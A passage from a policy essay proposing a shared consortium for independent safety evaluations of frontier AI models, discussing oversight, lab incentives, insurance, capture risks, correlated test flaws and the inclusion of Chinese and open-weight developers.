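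For public oversight, the consortium could give regulators a non-voting seat on its board, as GLEIF does. Brundage and colleagues go further and propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US body that oversees company auditors. This non-profit could revoke an evaluator's accreditation, and government would approve its standards. The international network of government institutes could also provide observers, and UK AISI expects the network's shared methods to make evaluations easier to compare. But the network's members also have national interests. According to NIST (2026), the American institute will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. Observers from several countries would therefore reassure foreign labs more than observers from a single government.

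### What could bring a lab in

A common system would save labs some legal work and repeated testing, but the legal saving is trivial for companies of this size. The main constraint is a shortage of qualified people. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people on the safety of the most capable AI. Those people could test more models if they spent less time on contracts and on rebuilding their tests for each lab.

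In many industries, companies pay for independent safety certificates because buyers avoid products without them. AI customers have less reason to demand such certificates, because if a lab's model helps a stranger make a toxin, the customers who use it to write reports or assess loans do not bear most of the harm. They have more reason to pay for evidence that the model is reliable. Governments are an exception because they buy AI and also have to deal with attacks. Brundage and colleagues want them to write audit requirements into their contracts.

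Insurers care about harm to strangers when the company they insure might have to pay for it. The AI Underwriting Company has proposed a standard that would help insurers offer better terms to businesses that use audited models. This would resemble the Basel capital rules, because a lab's customers would immediately benefit from its audit. The strength of this incentive depends on whether courts hold labs liable and whether insurers will cover catastrophes, which some are unwilling to do.

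In finance, law seems to have been the strongest influence on adoption, since use of the Legal Entity Identifier grew fastest under mandates. The EU code already calls for its signatories to get independent evaluations, with an exception for labs that cannot find a qualified evaluator. A public list of accredited evaluators ready to work under a standard agreement would make that exception hard to claim.

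### Objections and replies

The least willing member may set the standard. If five labs would accept 20 days of testing and one insists on five days, the shared text may require only five. ISDA handled such disputes with the schedule. Labs could likewise sign a text that offers all three access levels, with each published record showing which level a lab chose. But a minimum can still become the norm, as the many lapsed company identifiers suggest. Brundage and colleagues see a similar danger in financial auditing, where following procedures can distract auditors from the larger problem.

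Large labs could also capture the system, because they would supply most of the money and much of the expertise. Gruetzemacher and colleagues use CERN, the European physics laboratory, as an example of how to limit this. Its member states pay in proportion to the size of their economies, but each has one vote. Larger states have sometimes tried to gain influence to match their payments and have mostly failed. This is encouraging, but a company could leave a voluntary consortium far more easily than a state could leave CERN. Keeping labs out of votes on tests would remove their most direct means of capture, and a financial reserve like SWIFT's would let the consortium survive if a large lab left. A lab that stayed a member but refused unwelcome changes would be harder to deal with.

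The most serious objection is that one flawed test could mislead every lab. If all the labs used the same biology test and it missed an important ability, they would all wrongly conclude that their models were safe. LIBOR had a similar weakness, because an error in that one rate affected contracts around the world.

A shared evaluation system should standardize the contract, the format and the identifiers but keep several tests. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes replication, which repeats a lab's own test, from "robustness" assessments, in which outsiders use different methods to see whether the lab's conclusion holds. A common system needs both. Suppose each of two tests misses a dangerous ability 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it only 4% of the time, but if they share the same flaw, the second adds nothing. Evaluators who write their own questions and build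 their own harnesses are less likely to share a flaw. Their scores are harder to compare, however, so the consortium might use one common test for comparisons and let evaluators choose the second.

Finally, members may worry most about developers outside the system. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release, although Shanghai AI Lab's safety framework mentions independent auditing. An access agreement between labs will not remove the legal barriers to including Chinese developers. Chinese law restricts sending some data abroad, and American export controls and investment rules create barriers in the other direction.

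A technical standard might spread more widely than an access agreement. Huawei joined the Agentic AI Foundation in February 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), so a large Chinese company is willing to work on shared AI software in the same organisation as Anthropic and OpenAI. Adopting a public test format would likewise not require a Chinese lab to show anyone its models.

Developers that publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are in one way easier to include in a shared evaluation system, because anyone can download the model and test it without a contract. But those results come too late to stop the release, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Developers can also test before release. Before OpenAI published its open model gpt-oss, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in areas such as biology and cyberattacks. Few organisations outside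 the big labs could have repeated that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and changed the final procedure in response to their comments. An open developer with a much smaller budget might not be able to run the experiment, so a consortium that wanted to include such developers would have to lend them computing power and staff.
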